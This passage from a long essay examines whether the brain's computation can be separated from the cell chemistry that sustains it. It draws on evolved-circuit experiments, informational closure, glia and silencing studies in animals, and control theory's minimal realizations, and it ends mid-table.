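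Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. Only about half of the cells and wires had any connected path to the output. A second program picked cells at random and clamped each one's output to a constant value, removing the clamp if performance dropped. In the end, 32 cells could not all be clamped without making the circuit worse. Some of these had no connected path to the output. Clamping one of them severely degraded performance, even though its output was connected to nothing. Thompson suggests that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

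An investigator with a perfect wiring diagram would have classed those cells as incidental, and might also have classed the power supply as upkeep, even though it may have been carrying part of the signal.

The search program wrongly clamped some cells in one corner because the loss from clamping any one of them was too small for it to detect. The loss was obvious once it had clamped them all. Thompson had to check these cells by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

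The experiment also offers some support for separation, because 68 of the 100 cells were unnecessary and a fairly simple search found them. The circuit's dependence on physics also followed a pattern, because selection had made it robust to conditions that varied while it was evolving and let it depend on those that stayed the same. It worked throughout the ten-degree range of temperatures in which it had evolved, but made errors at 23.5 and 43 degrees. When Thompson loaded it onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, but another 100 generations of evolution there produced a perfect circuit again.

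If natural selection works in the same way, Hanson and Cao could each be right, but about different variables. Brains have always had to work through fevers, missed meals and knocks, so selection should have made their signals fairly insensitive to these. But adenosine has always been present in brains, so there has been no selection pressure against relying on it.

### Computation at several scales at once

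The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru centre their theory of what brains do, *biological computationalism*, on this entanglement. In Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness*, Milinkovic describes three properties of the brain's computation. It is hybrid, because discrete events such as spikes both shape and depend on continuous quantities such as voltages and chemical gradients. It is *scale-inseparable*, meaning that the algorithm cannot be separated from the physical machinery that carries it out. And it is metabolically grounded, because a limited energy supply shapes what the brain can represent and learn.

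Milinkovic and Aru, in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, contrast the brain with a laptop. A laptop's software needs power, but its steps do not depend on the details of the transistors, because programs use a fixed set of instructions regardless of how the processor carries them out. They think this arrangement would take too much energy for a brain, which can save energy by reusing the same processes across scales instead of keeping the scales apart. McLean makes a similar argument, and notes that chips whose hardware is more closely matched to their software can be 10,000 times more energy-efficient than general-purpose processors.

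Milinkovic and Aru argue that energy shapes neural computation, citing neurons that adjust their potassium channels instead of adding sodium channels, which reduces the energy each spike uses. Other neurons do not spike and instead transmit smoothly varying voltages, which can carry more information per second than spikes and use less energy.

Both examples show that the need to save energy has influenced how neurons are built, but they don't show that a model of the finished neuron has to keep track of energy. The need to save battery power has influenced nearly every chip in a phone, yet a programmer can usually ignore the battery until it runs low. A model of a neuron would have to include energy if energy affected the computation while it was happening, and energy's influence on the neuron's design isn't evidence that it does.

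Energy limits may even favour separate levels. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) observes that organisms survive by controlling themselves and their surroundings, and that some kinds of control need far fewer resources than others. It is easy to warm a glass of water, for example, but almost impossible to steer one of its molecules. An organism whose large-scale states reliably lead to other large-scale states can control itself without managing the small-scale details. There have therefore been evolutionary pressures both to keep levels apart and to mix them, and only measurements can show which happened in a given part of the brain.

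Milinkovic sums up the theory by saying that in the brain "the algorithm is the substrate". SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) objects that this is also true of laptops, since software is a configuration of hardware and loading a program physically changes the machine's memory. This is a fair criticism of the slogan, but the theory depends on a different claim, that nobody can predict what a brain will do next from a description that leaves out the finer detail.

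### When a coarse description is enough

McLean sets three conditions for a description of the brain to count as its software. It must be simple enough for a computer on Earth to simulate, it must be causally closed, and it must encode every detail of the person's conscious experience. The third condition concerns consciousness rather than performance. The first two are hard to meet together. A description that includes only which neurons are firing is simple but not causally closed, because other things influence firing, and each one a modeller adds makes the description less simple.

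Rosas and colleagues turn the second condition into mathematics. Let X be a fine description of a system and Z a coarse one, obtained from X by throwing detail away. The expression I(A; B | C) stands for the number of bits of information that A adds about B for someone who already knows C. Over a single time step, the coarse level is *informationally closed* if

I(X_t ; Z_{t+1} | Z_t) = 0

Informational closure means that once the coarse present state is known, the fine present state adds no information about the coarse future. The full definition covers the whole past and any stretch of the future, but the one-step version is enough if the next fine state depends only on the present one. Rosas and his co-authors prove that informational closure is equivalent to causal closure as they define it. They add that closure shows for certain what an intervention would do only if X is a complete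 description of the system. Investigators observe only a small part of a brain, so calling a level closed on the basis of their recordings is a best guess.

As an example, take a neuron that either fires (S = 1) or stays silent (S = 0) at each step, with an energy supply that is either normal (A = 1) or low (A = 0). The fine description is S and A together, and the coarse one is S alone. In the first version, the neuron alternates between firing and silence whatever its energy supply is doing:

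S_{t+1} = 1 − S_t
A_{t+1} = 1 with probability 0.99, otherwise 0

Here A adds no information about the neuron's next state, so the coarse level is closed. In the second version, a silent neuron can fire only if its energy supply is normal:

S_{t+1} = (1 − S_t) × A_t
A_{t+1} = 1 with probability 0.99, otherwise 0

The coarse level is no longer closed. After a silent step, someone who knows only S will predict a spike and be wrong 1 per cent of the time. Knowing A would remove that uncertainty of 0.081 bits. After a spike, A adds nothing, because silence follows either way. The neuron is silent about half the time, so knowing A adds an average of 0.04 bits per step, out of about one bit to predict. If the energy supply were low half the time, knowing A would add 0.67 of the 0.92 bits to predict, and the coarse description would supply only the other 0.25.

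The neuron works in exactly the same way in both cases, so listing the routes by which ATP can affect firing, as Cao's passage does, is not enough. An investigator also has to know how much ATP varies in a working brain and how much firing depends on it within that range.

A coarse level can be closed even when a great deal happens beneath it. *Software in the natural world* includes a model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. If q is 0.5 and 30 of the 40 molecules are on the left, the number on the left falls by one with probability 0.5 × 30/40 = 0.375 and rises by one with probability 0.125. These probabilities are the same whichever 30 molecules are on the left, so the count is a closed level.

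Suppose, in a variation on their example, that ten of the molecules are permanently stuck to the walls. The count will fall with probability 0.25 if all ten are on the left and 0.375 if all ten are on the right. The count alone no longer determines this probability, but a modeller can close the level again by adding just one number, the count of stuck molecules on the left.

McLean thinks the additions would not stop so soon in a brain. How ATP spreads depends on electromagnetic fields, ion channels and temperature, among other things, so a model that included ATP would have to include them as well. How many mechanisms the model ends up needing depends on how quickly the influences weaken. Suppose each mechanism a modeller adds brings in, on average, m others whose effects exceed the tolerance. If m is less than one, each original addition leads to a total of 1/(1 − m) mechanisms, which is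 two if m is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If m is one or more, the additions continue until the model includes the physics of the whole tissue. Cao and McLean give reasons to think m is above zero, but their argument works only if m is close to one or higher.

### Glia and signals without wires

Experiments on glia give the clearest evidence that the firing of neurons is not self-contained. Cao cites a 2016 study in which Ma and colleagues found that astrocytes directly control two behaviours in fruit flies, the startle response and movement guided by chemicals.

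*Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior* (Mu et al., 2019) reports experiments on zebrafish larvae swimming in virtual reality. When swimming no longer moved the scene, the larvae kept trying for tens of seconds and then gave up for a while. Neurons that release norepinephrine, a chemical involved in arousal, responded to the failed attempts, and calcium in nearby astrocytes rose as the failures accumulated. By destroying some cells and artificially activating others, the researchers showed that these neurons gradually activated the astrocytes, which then suppressed swimming.

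In 2025, *Science* published several studies of how norepinephrine acts through astrocytes. Chen and colleagues found that in zebrafish, norepinephrine causes astrocytes to release ATP, which turns into adenosine outside the cells and suppresses swimming by acting on neurons in the hindbrain. Lefton and colleagues found that norepinephrine no longer weakened the mouse synapses they studied after they deleted its receptors from astrocytes. The weakening did not depend on the receptors on neurons. Guttenplan and colleagues found that in flies, a related signal determines whether astrocytes respond to other neurotransmitters.

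In the zebrafish, then, ATP signals that swimming has repeatedly failed, and the fish's behaviour depends on that signal. This is much stronger evidence than the mouse memory study provides, because the astrocytes' activity tracks something about the task and changing that activity changes what the animal does. By the definitions used here, these astrocytes are task-relevant, and a model of only the neurons would leave out part of what makes the fish give up.

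But a modeller could add what is missing without including all of the astrocytes' chemistry. Their contribution resembles a running total that rises with each failed attempt and stops the swimming when it gets high enough. One slow variable might be enough to represent it, much as one extra number was enough for the stuck molecules. The experiments also don't suggest that a model of giving up would have to include how astrocytes supply neurons with energy. They add some glial activity to the processes the task needs, and leave open whether other processes would have to be added too.

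*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi et al., 2023) tested whether the worm's wiring alone is enough to predict how signals travel between its neurons. Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording calcium activity in the others. Their measurements, which covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring. Part of the reason was that neurons release small proteins called neuropeptides, which can drift to other neurons and activate them in less than a second, even where no wire connects the two. This may help explain why decades of work with the worm's wiring diagram have not produced a convincing simulation of its behaviour.

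However, the measurements form a fairly simple table of how each neuron responds when another is active. That table predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did, although it contains no neuropeptides, ATP or energy supplies. The chemistry affects the numbers in the table, but a modeller who has the numbers may not need to model the chemistry, at least until the worm becomes hungry or sleepy and the numbers change.

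### How far simplified models get

If cell upkeep constantly interfered with signalling, models that ignored it should perform badly. In *Predicting spike timing of neocortical pyramidal neurons by simple threshold models*, Jolivet and colleagues (2006) tested such a model on 24 neurons from rat cortex. They injected a fluctuating current into each cell and predicted its spikes with a simple model, in which the neuron fires when a smoothed version of the input crosses a threshold that shifts with its recent activity. The model predicted up to 75 per cent of the spikes to within two milliseconds. Some of the remaining error was unavoidable because a real neuron's response to the same input varies.

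However, the test conditions favoured the model. The neurons were in slices of tissue, and the current went straight into the cell body, bypassing the synapses where much of the chemistry on Cao's list has its effects. Cao also warns that neurons in slices can behave in ways that are rare in a living brain. The result shows that upkeep adds little to the last step, from current to spike, while conditions are steady. It is much weaker evidence about how a neuron in a living animal turns chemical signals into that current.

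In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled a whole circuit, the fruit fly's motion-detecting pathways, using the measured wiring of 64 cell types. They treated the properties of the cells and synapses as unknown and adjusted them until the network could detect motion in videos. The model's predictions agreed with the results of 26 earlier experimental studies, although the researchers had not fitted it to recordings from any of the neurons.

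This is good evidence that, for one visual task, researchers can predict much of what neurons do without modelling their metabolism. But the adjusted properties could include the average effects of the missing chemistry, as the worm's table does. The model also deals with a fast response to moving images and leaves out the fly's hunger, sleep and arousal. Cao's mechanisms should matter most in those conditions, so the success of the fly model is compatible with the failure of the neuron-only account of zebrafish.

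### From influence to importance

One reader of McLean's essay objected that perfect closure fails for laptops too. The reader's own laptop had a wiring problem that affected its behaviour, and nobody would include that in an abstract model of a computer. McLean agreed that closure comes in degrees, but replied that brains have less of it than people tend to expect. Another reader suggested that almost perfect closure might mean 99.9 per cent and approximate closure perhaps 95 per cent. By that standard, the neuron that ran low on energy 1 per cent of the time would have approximate closure, since its firing alone supplied about 96 per cent of the information about its next state.

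Whether 96 per cent is good enough depends on the kind of error. Sandberg and Bostrom would tolerate errors smaller than the brain's own noise, but that allowance does not cover errors that all go in the same direction. A model that ignored the energy supply would make errors of this kind, because its neuron would always fire slightly too often.

Another objection was that McLean had shown only that many mechanisms could influence firing, when the argument requires at least one of them to play a major computational role. Fluctuations in ATP might only add errors, in which case a model without them would perform the same computation more accurately. Or they might change how individual neurons fire without changing what the network computes, because the network has plenty of redundancy. Cao quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta on a similar possibility, that living, metabolising cells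 may be crucial to how a brain works and yet maintain stable patterns despite constant disturbance, as a tornado keeps its spiral shape while air moves through it. Cao doubts that such patterns exist at a level that other materials could reproduce.

McLean conceded that each mechanism was a weak candidate on its own, but argued that with so many of them, at least one is quite likely to matter. If 20 candidates each have an independent 10 per cent chance of mattering, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. But the chances are probably not independent. If selection has made brains robust to chemical fluctuations in general, most of the candidates will fail for the same reason, and the chance that any of them matters will be lower than 88 per cent.

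Even if the figure is right, it supports a weaker conclusion than McLean needs. On the same assumptions, the expected number of mechanisms that matter is only two, and readers pointed out that a simulation might include them with a little extra code. McLean replied that each would bring in others. That would make a simulation impractical only if m were high, and the cases in which researchers have traced a mechanism all the way to behaviour do not suggest that it is. The zebrafish's astrocytes, for example, seem to need one extra variable. But these cases were simple enough to trace, so they may not be typical.

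Cao's claim is about the full range of an ordinary animal's mental states, so it is narrower than the word "inextricably" suggests. Cao is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about using other materials to reproduce very specific capacities under restricted conditions, because far fewer of the brain's properties will matter. Cao allows, for instance, that someone duplicating only a few hundred milliseconds of perception or action could perhaps ignore how neurons rewire themselves, though anyone interested in learning or memory could not.

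## The view that the division depends on the task and the standard applied

Cao's concession about narrow capacities comes close to the third view, that calling a process "incidental" is incomplete without saying which task it is incidental to, under what conditions, compared with what alternative, and how much loss of performance is acceptable.

Whether a neuron is incidental can depend on the task. In *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, Paclet and Duprat (2026) discuss a model in which a spinal circuit controls an elbow through two opposed muscles, one that bends the joint and one that straightens it. In a much simpler version, suppose that the joint's angle depends on the difference between the two pulls and its stiffness on their sum. If the muscles pull with strengths of 5 and 3, the difference is 2 and the sum is 8. A neuron that adds 4 to both pulls raises the sum to 16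 but leaves the difference at 2, so it is incidental to holding the arm at a given angle but relevant to stiffening it.

Now suppose somebody knocks the arm, moving the joint by 16 degrees divided by its stiffness. The joint moves 2 degrees if the neuron is silent and 1 degree if it is active, so the neuron now affects how well the arm holds its angle. The arm needs the neuron if the task allows an error of 1.5 degrees, but the neuron is incidental again if the task allows 3 degrees.

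Paclet and Duprat make the same point about *degeneracy*, the ability of structurally different parts or arrangements to produce the same result. In their example, two settings of a spinal circuit bend the elbow by 43 and 47 degrees. They treat the settings as equivalent if the output is the size of the movement, but not if it is the timing of the motor neurons' firing. Even treating the movements as the same size assumes a tolerance of at least four degrees. Equivalence also depends on the conditions. In a 2021 study they cite, two crab stomach circuits behaved alike at first, diverged under one disturbance and stayed alike under another.

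### Brain areas with many uses

In 2010, the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson gave the third view some of its best-known support with his theory of *neural reuse*. According to the theory, evolution and learning mostly produce new abilities by combining existing circuits in new ways, instead of building a dedicated circuit for each. Anderson reviewed 1,469 brain-imaging experiments on eleven kinds of task, including language, memory, vision and movement. A typical large region of the cortex was active in nine of the eleven. If most regions are this versatile, the location of a process is little help in working out which tasks need it.

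Imaging can't establish how many tasks *need* a region, since a region may be active without contributing to the task, like the monitor in the toy circuit. Two tasks may also share a region without sharing any of its neurons. And the experiments Anderson reviewed measured differences in activity, usually between a task and a control task. If the control for reading words is staring at a blank screen, much of the visual cortex will appear to be involved in reading. Most of that activity will cancel out if the control is looking at strings of nonsense letters, even though the visual cortex did the same thing while the person was reading.

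Philosophers disagree about what reuse implies for the function of a brain area. In Anderson's 2010 account, each area can have a fixed basic operation that many tasks use. Daniel Burnston argues that for some areas no single operation fits all the evidence, so any description of what the area does has to include the context, such as the kind of stimulus and the task. His main example is the middle temporal area, or MT, a part of the visual cortex that neuroscientists usually associate with motion but whose neurons also respond to depth. Joseph McCaffrey thinks that only some areas contribute the same operation to every task, and that investigators have to find out case by case which ones do.

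### Changing the part and changing the performance

After specifying a task, one still needs a way to decide which parts belong to the mechanism that performs it. In 2007, Craver proposed a test called *mutual manipulability*, under which a part belongs to the mechanism if changing the part changes the performance and changing the performance changes the part.

The test sorts the toy circuit correctly. Only the relay passes both halves of the test, because the pump doesn't respond to the input and the monitor doesn't affect the output. The result depends on the task. If the task were to turn on M instead of O, M would be the output and O would be the bystander.

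Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected that nobody can carry out the second half of the test. On the theory of causation Craver used, an experimenter who wants to know whether A affects B must change A without also changing B by some other route. But a performance consists of the activity of its parts, so anything that changes the performance changes some of the parts directly. Similarly, a basketball team's total can't go up unless some player scores, and it would be odd to say that the higher total caused the player to score. Baumgartner and Gebharter suggested that if investigators keep finding that they can't change a performance without changing certain parts, the best explanation may be that the performance partly consists of what those parts do.

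In their 2021 reply, Craver, Glennan and Povich reinterpreted the experiments. An investigator who taps a worm and records from its neurons acts on the input to the performance, not on the whole performance. The input is a separate event from the firing of the neurons, and the tap causes the firing in the ordinary way. The other half of the test also involves ordinary causation, from the part to the output, which is why their definition of a relevant part mentions only input and output.

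The reply removes the objection, but it works best for tasks with a clear beginning and end. The input and output are easy to specify for pressing a lever when a light comes on, but much harder to specify for staying awake or daydreaming. Two investigators who chose different inputs and outputs could identify different mechanisms.

Blood supply is a harder case for the test than the toy circuit's pump. Starting a task increases blood flow in the active parts of the brain, which is what many scanners detect, and cutting off the blood supply stops the task. Blood supply therefore passes both halves of the 2007 test, although most people would call it an enabling condition. The 2021 version can exclude it by requiring overlapping ranges, because a task raises local blood flow somewhat, whereas an investigator usually has to reduce it a great deal to stop the task.

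### The same maze with different demands

In *Task-Dependent Changes in the Large-Scale Dynamics and Necessity of Cortical Regions*, Pinto, Rajan and colleagues (2019) changed what mice had to do while keeping their surroundings and movements much the same. The mice ran down a three-metre corridor in virtual reality and turned left or right for a reward. In the counting task, towers appeared briefly on both sides during the first two metres, and the reward was on the side with more towers. In the visible-marker task, the towers still appeared, but a tall marker showed the correct side from the start. In the memory task, there were no towers, and the marker disappeared for the last metre. The mice chose correctly on 69 per cent of trials in the counting task, 93 per cent with the visible marker and 73 per cent in the memory task.

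The researchers used a laser to silence 29 pairs of matching sites across the top of the cortex, one pair at a time. When the marker stayed visible, only silencing visual areas and, to a lesser extent, part of the premotor cortex made the mice perform significantly worse. In the counting and memory tasks, silencing any pair had this effect. The researchers ran more laser trials per site with the visible marker (about 271) than in the memory task (129), so a shortage of data doesn't explain the difference.

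The harder tasks probably need less of the cortex than the experiment suggested, because each laser spot silenced tissue up to two millimetres away, which in a mouse can include several areas. But weaker light, which silenced smaller patches, also had widespread effects.

Difficulty may explain part of how much performance fell in the three tasks, but it doesn't explain why the pattern changed between them. Silencing had a larger effect in harder tasks, with a correlation of 0.88, which could mean that all three tasks use the same areas and the harder ones are easier to disrupt. Pinto and colleagues argue against this explanation because even the weakest light did not make the map for the counting task match the one for the visible-marker task. The counting and memory tasks also differed from each other, although they were about equally difficult. Silencing the front of the cortex made mice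 strongly favour one side in the counting task, while sites farther back and nearer the midline had the larger effect in the memory task.

The way researchers measure a loss in performance can also affect which processes they count as necessary. Chance in these tasks is 50 per cent. Mice in the counting task score 19.3 points above chance, so a five-point drop removes 26 per cent of that margin. In the task with the visible marker, the margin is 42.7 points, and the same drop removes 12 per cent of it. Pinto and colleagues compared tasks by the share of the margin that remained. Someone who compared raw percentages might judge the same loss tolerable in both tasks or in neither.

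The areas a task needs can change without a change in the brain's wiring. The researchers trained an artificial network to perform both the counting task and the visible-marker task with one fixed set of connections. They argue, based on the network's behaviour, that the difference in computation between the two tasks could be enough to explain their results.

### The same task after different training

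If necessity depended only on the task and the tolerance, two animals that performed the same task equally well should need the same brain areas. Arlt, Barroso-Luque and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive experience alters cortical involvement in goal-directed navigation*, found that such animals may need different ones. Their mice ran through a virtual Y-shaped maze in which horizontal or vertical bars on the walls indicated whether the reward was on the left or the right. One group learned only this simple task. A second group first learned a version in which the bars disappeared partway through the maze, and a third first learned a version in which the meaning of the bars switched several times a session. The second and third groups then moved to the simple task for two weeks.

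All three groups did equally well on the simple task when the laser was off. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on that task when the researchers silenced the posterior parietal cortex or the retrosplenial cortex, two areas that help animals navigate. Chance is 50 per cent.

| Earlier training | Parietal cortex silenced | Retrosplenial cortex silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Simple task only | 90 | 77 |
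| Delay task | 67 | 62 |
| Switching task | 67 | 61 |

If performing the task means choosing correctly at least 75 per cent of the time, mice that had learned only the simple task need neither area, and mice from the other two groups need both. If the standard is 80 per cent, every group needs the retrosplenial cortex. If it is 60 per cent, no group needs either area.

The experienced mice did well from the first session after the change, and those from the switching task soon stopped behaving at the start of each session as if they had to work out the current rule. This suggests that they were not simply treating the simple task as the old, harder one. Their earlier training also did not make these areas important for every task. In an even easier task, in which mice ran towards a visible target, silencing either area had a similarly small effect whether or not the mice had experience of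 the complex tasks. Arlt and colleagues suggest that the retrosplenial cortex may help with basic navigation in both easy tasks, which would explain why silencing it had some effect even on mice that had learned only the simple task.

Training monkeys has also made a brain area necessary for a task in some cases and unnecessary in others. *Structure and Function Come Unglued in the Visual Cortex* (Wallisch and Movshon, 2008) describes an experiment by Chowdhury and DeAngelis on area MT. Monkeys first learned a coarse depth task, in which they judged whether a surface made of dots was nearer or farther than the point they were looking at, amid a cloud of distracting dots. Injecting muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into MT made them worse at it. The same monkeys then learned a fine depth task, in which they judged whether a disc of dots was slightly in front of or behind the ring around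 it. After that, silencing MT impaired neither task.

Liu and Pack (2017) found the opposite change in *The Contribution of Area MT to Visual Motion Perception Depends on Training*. After two monkeys had practised judging which way a striped pattern was drifting, silencing MT had little effect on their judgements. After several weeks of practice with moving dots, silencing MT severely impaired their judgements of both the dots and the stripes. With MT working normally, they were no better or worse at judging the stripes than before. According to McGill University, where Liu and Pack worked, the effects of practising with dots were still detectable weeks later.

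People may show similar changes. *Increase in MST activity correlates with visual motion learning* cites experiments that used magnetic stimulation to disrupt either the visual area V3a or the human counterpart of MT. In one, stimulating V3a disrupted judgements of dots that all moved together, while stimulating the counterpart of MT disrupted judgements when only 40 per cent of the dots did. In another, after people had practised with dots that all moved together, stimulating V3a disrupted both kinds of judgement and stimulating the counterpart of MT disrupted neither.

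In the monkeys, the change seems to have been mainly in how the rest of the brain used MT. The neurons' responses to depth did not change in the first experiment, and their sensitivity to the stripes did not detectably change in the second. Chowdhury and DeAngelis propose that MT's signals were too unreliable for fine depth, so the areas that make the decision began to rely on a better source and then used that source for coarse depth as well. If they are right, a process can go from task-relevant to incidental without changing, because its relevance depends on whether anything downstream uses it.

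MT itself also changed, however. Laamerad, Liu and Pack (2023), in *Decision-related activity and movement selection in primate visual cortex*, measured how well the firing of individual neurons predicted the monkeys' choices about the stripes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The monkeys reported each choice with an eye movement. Some neurons preferred motion that called for an eye movement towards the part of the scene they responded to, and others preferred motion that called for one away from it. Before the dot training, the average was 0.51 for both groups. Afterwards, it was 0.55 for the first group and 0.49 for the second. Silencing MT now also biased the monkeys' eye movements away from the part of the scene that the silenced neurons responded to, which it had not done before. MT had apparently acquired a role in selecting movements, which is easier to reconcile with Burnston's account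 than with one fixed operation per area.

### Whether the division is arbitrary

Investigators choose the task and the tolerance, but once they have stated those choices, they can't choose the result. They can decide that 75 per cent correct is good enough, for example, but they have to silence the parietal cortex to find out which mice reach it. A critic could still say that a division that moves this easily is arbitrary, because investigators can put any process on either side by choosing a suitable task and tolerance. This is partly right, since every process is relevant to some task, even if only the contrived task of producing that process.

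Changing the tolerance for lost performance cannot add one process to the needed set while removing another. Let Lᵢ be the loss of performance from silencing process i alone, and let N(t) be the set of processes for which Lᵢ is greater than a tolerance t. If u is a looser tolerance than t, every process in N(u) is also in N(t). Loosening the tolerance can therefore only remove processes, starting with those whose silencing reduces performance least. A change of task, conditions or training can alter the order in which processes drop out because it changes the losses themselves, which an experiment can measure.

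The more serious difficulty is that the description of the task may leave out something important. In Arlt's experiment, the bars, the maze and the normal level of performance were the same for all three groups, so an accurate claim about which areas the task needs must also include the animals' training. If such claims also had to include every other detail of an animal's life, each division might hold for only one animal at one time. It would still be objective but of little use.

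The evidence so far doesn't suggest things are this bad. The differences between Arlt's groups were clear with only four or five mice in each, and the parietal cortex still mattered in the experienced mice two weeks after they changed tasks. Differences in training can be large enough to matter and regular enough to study, but they mean that a result from highly trained laboratory animals may not apply to untrained ones, even if the task is the same.

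### How the other two views would respond

Someone who thinks the needed processes can be separated can accept the results of all these experiments. Training changed which processes the animals used, but there may still have been a definite set of them at each stage. Hanson's argument about emulation also doesn't depend on that set being the same for every task. An emulation has to do whatever the original person does, so the relevant division is between processes that matter to at least one of the person's activities and those that matter to none. A scan of a trained brain would also capture the effects of its training.

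The further claim that the boundary stays in much the same place across most reasonable choices is harder to defend. It holds for the parietal cortex in mice that learned only the simple task, because they scored 90 per cent without it, which would meet most standards. But for the retrosplenial cortex in the same mice, standards of 75 and 80 per cent seem equally reasonable and give opposite answers about whether the task needs it.

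Someone who thinks computation and cell upkeep are inseparable could reply that these experiments test the wrong boundary, because they compare one group of neurons with another. A laser or muscimol stops neurons from firing but doesn't separate their signalling from the chemistry that keeps them alive, so the results can't show that the signalling can be described without the chemistry.

They could add that a task is only a description of inputs and outputs, and that such descriptions are easy to produce. Polger and Shapiro, in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, point out that digestion can be described as a function from undigested to digested food, which is a poor reason to call the stomach a computer. Likewise, finding a coarse description that fits one task within some tolerance doesn't show that the brain itself works at that level. Supporters of the third view can agree,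 since they claim only that the division holds for the stated task.

The first two views differ most over what happens as the list of tasks grows. Suppose each new task has a 2 per cent chance of needing any given process, independently of the other tasks. After 200 tasks, only 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent, of the processes would be incidental to all of them. Cao's argument about the full range of an animal's mental states implies that much of the cell's chemistry would similarly turn out to be needed for some task. But if some processes, such as the jiggling of individual atoms, have no chance of mattering to any task, they will remain incidental however long the list becomes. Hanson expects this to be true of most of the brain's physical detail.

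## What behaviour alone can reveal about the inside

Testing Hanson's expectation that most of the brain's physical detail is incidental requires data. Behavioural data is the easiest kind to collect because it doesn't require opening the skull. But even unlimited, noise-free behavioural data would fit many different internal arrangements. Mathematicians and engineers proved this in the 1950s and 1960s for two simple kinds of system, and their proofs also show what behaviour can determine about the inside.

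### The part that lies between input and output

In a *linear* system, effects add up, so doubling the input doubles the response. If the system's parts don't change over time, two equations describe it:

x' = Ax + Bu
y = Cx

Here u is the input, y is the output, and x is a list of internal quantities, such as the firing rates of neurons. x' is how fast each internal quantity is changing. A is a table of numbers that gives the effect of each internal quantity on itself and the others. B gives the effect of the input on each of them, and C gives the effect of each on the output. Someone with only behavioural data knows u and y and has to infer the rest.

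A state of the system is *controllable* if some input can take the system from rest to that state. It is *observable* if the system, starting in that state and receiving no input, produces some output. The control theorist Kalman (1963) proved in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* that every linear system can be divided into four parts by combining its variables in the right way. The examples in the table are loose analogies from the brain and the toy circuit.

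| | Affects the output | Does not affect the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Input affects it** | A relay that passes the signal on | A monitor that registers the signal |
| **Input does not affect it** | A slow drift in alertness | A rhythm with no link to the task |

If the system starts at rest, its response to any input depends only on the part that is both controllable and observable, whether the other parts are large, small or missing. Friedland's *Controllability and Observability* gives an example with four variables, one for each combination of controllable or not and observable or not, that responds to inputs exactly as a single variable would. If the system did not start at rest, a drift in alertness could show up, but only as variation unrelated to the stimulus, which most investigators would treat as noise.

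The controllable and observable part is also the smallest system with the same behaviour, which engineers call the *minimal realization*. Kalman proved that it is unique up to a change of coordinates, so if two minimal systems behave identically, each variable in one is a fixed mixture of the variables in the other, and the mixing is reversible. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, complained that engineers had made mistakes about stability by treating the input-output relation as a full description of the system. It is a full description only if everything inside the system is controllable and observable.

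Kalman's result offers a way to start from a system's behaviour and derive the part needed to produce it, leaving out everything incidental. However, it identifies that part only up to a change of coordinates, so the model's variables may be mixtures of the original ones. This may not matter to an engineer, but a neuroscientist wants to know which neurons are needed, and the needed part may not correspond to any particular set of neurons.

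### Two neurons and one idle direction

Suppose a circuit has two neurons with activities x1 and x2:

x1' = −x1 + u
x2' = −2x2 + u
y = x1

Both neurons respond to the input, but only x1 affects the output, so x2 is incidental. With a constant input of 1, x1 settles at 1, x2 settles at 0.5, and the output is 1.

Now suppose that in another animal two neurons carry z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. Substituting these into the equations gives

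z1' = −1.5z1 + 0.5z2 + 2u
z2' = 0.5z1 − 1.5z2
y = 0.5(z1 + z2)

The output is the same as before for every input. With a constant input of 1, z1 settles at 1.5 and z2 at 0.5, so the output is again 1. If an experimenter holds z2 at zero, z1 settles at 4/3 and the output falls to 2/3. If the experimenter holds z1 at zero, the output falls to zero, because the input reaches z2 only through z1. A third animal might have only the neuron x1.

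| Circuit | Normal output | First neuron held at zero | Second neuron held at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 alone | 1 | 0 | – |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| z1 and z2 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |

Behaviour can't show which of these circuits an animal has, so it can't show whether there is a second neuron or whether the task needs it.

The incidental process in the z circuit is a direction of joint activity, in which one neuron goes up as the other goes down. If an experimenter raises z1 by 0.3 and lowers z2 by 0.3, the output does not change, then or later. Raising both by 0.3 raises the output by 0.3. Researchers can look for directions of this kind with some methods of analysing recordings. Someone modelling the z circuit could leave this direction out, as Hanson would expect, and would end up with x1 alone. A surgeon could not cut it out, because neither neuron is itself incidental.

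Larger systems have the same problem. Kalman gives an example with four inputs and three outputs. A straightforward design uses eleven integrators, components that each store one variable, although nine would be enough. Kalman notes that one usually can't identify the redundant integrators without a change of variables, and that their nature depends on how the system was built, not on what it does. If brains are similar, their redundancy reflects how they evolved and developed, and behaviour won't reveal it.

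We can infer from behaviour the minimum number of variables needed to produce it, which is one in the example. We can also infer how fast that variable responds, because the output fades at a rate of 1 when the input stops. But this may not be the rate of any individual neuron, since each neuron in the z circuit would fade at a rate of 1.5 if the other were silent.

### Machines with a finite number of states

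In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore had reached a similar conclusion about machines that move step by step among a finite number of internal states. Suppose a machine receives either a flash or nothing at each step, and lights a lamp whenever the number of flashes so far is odd. It needs only two states, "even" and "odd". Another machine counts the flashes from 0 to 3, starts again at 0, and lights the lamp at 1 and 3. The difference between 0 and 2 never affects the lamp, so no one can tell the two machines apart by sending flashes and watching the lamp.

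Moore proved that for any machine that can get from any state to any other, there is only one smallest machine that outside experiments cannot distinguish from it, apart from differences in how the states are labelled. Kalman quotes this theorem and observes that it expresses the same abstract fact as the result for linear systems.

Even knowing how many states the machine has would not reveal what its parts do. Suppose two on-off neurons store the count from 0 to 3, using one of two codes:

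| Count | First code | Second code | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 00 | off |
| 1 | 01 | 01 | on |
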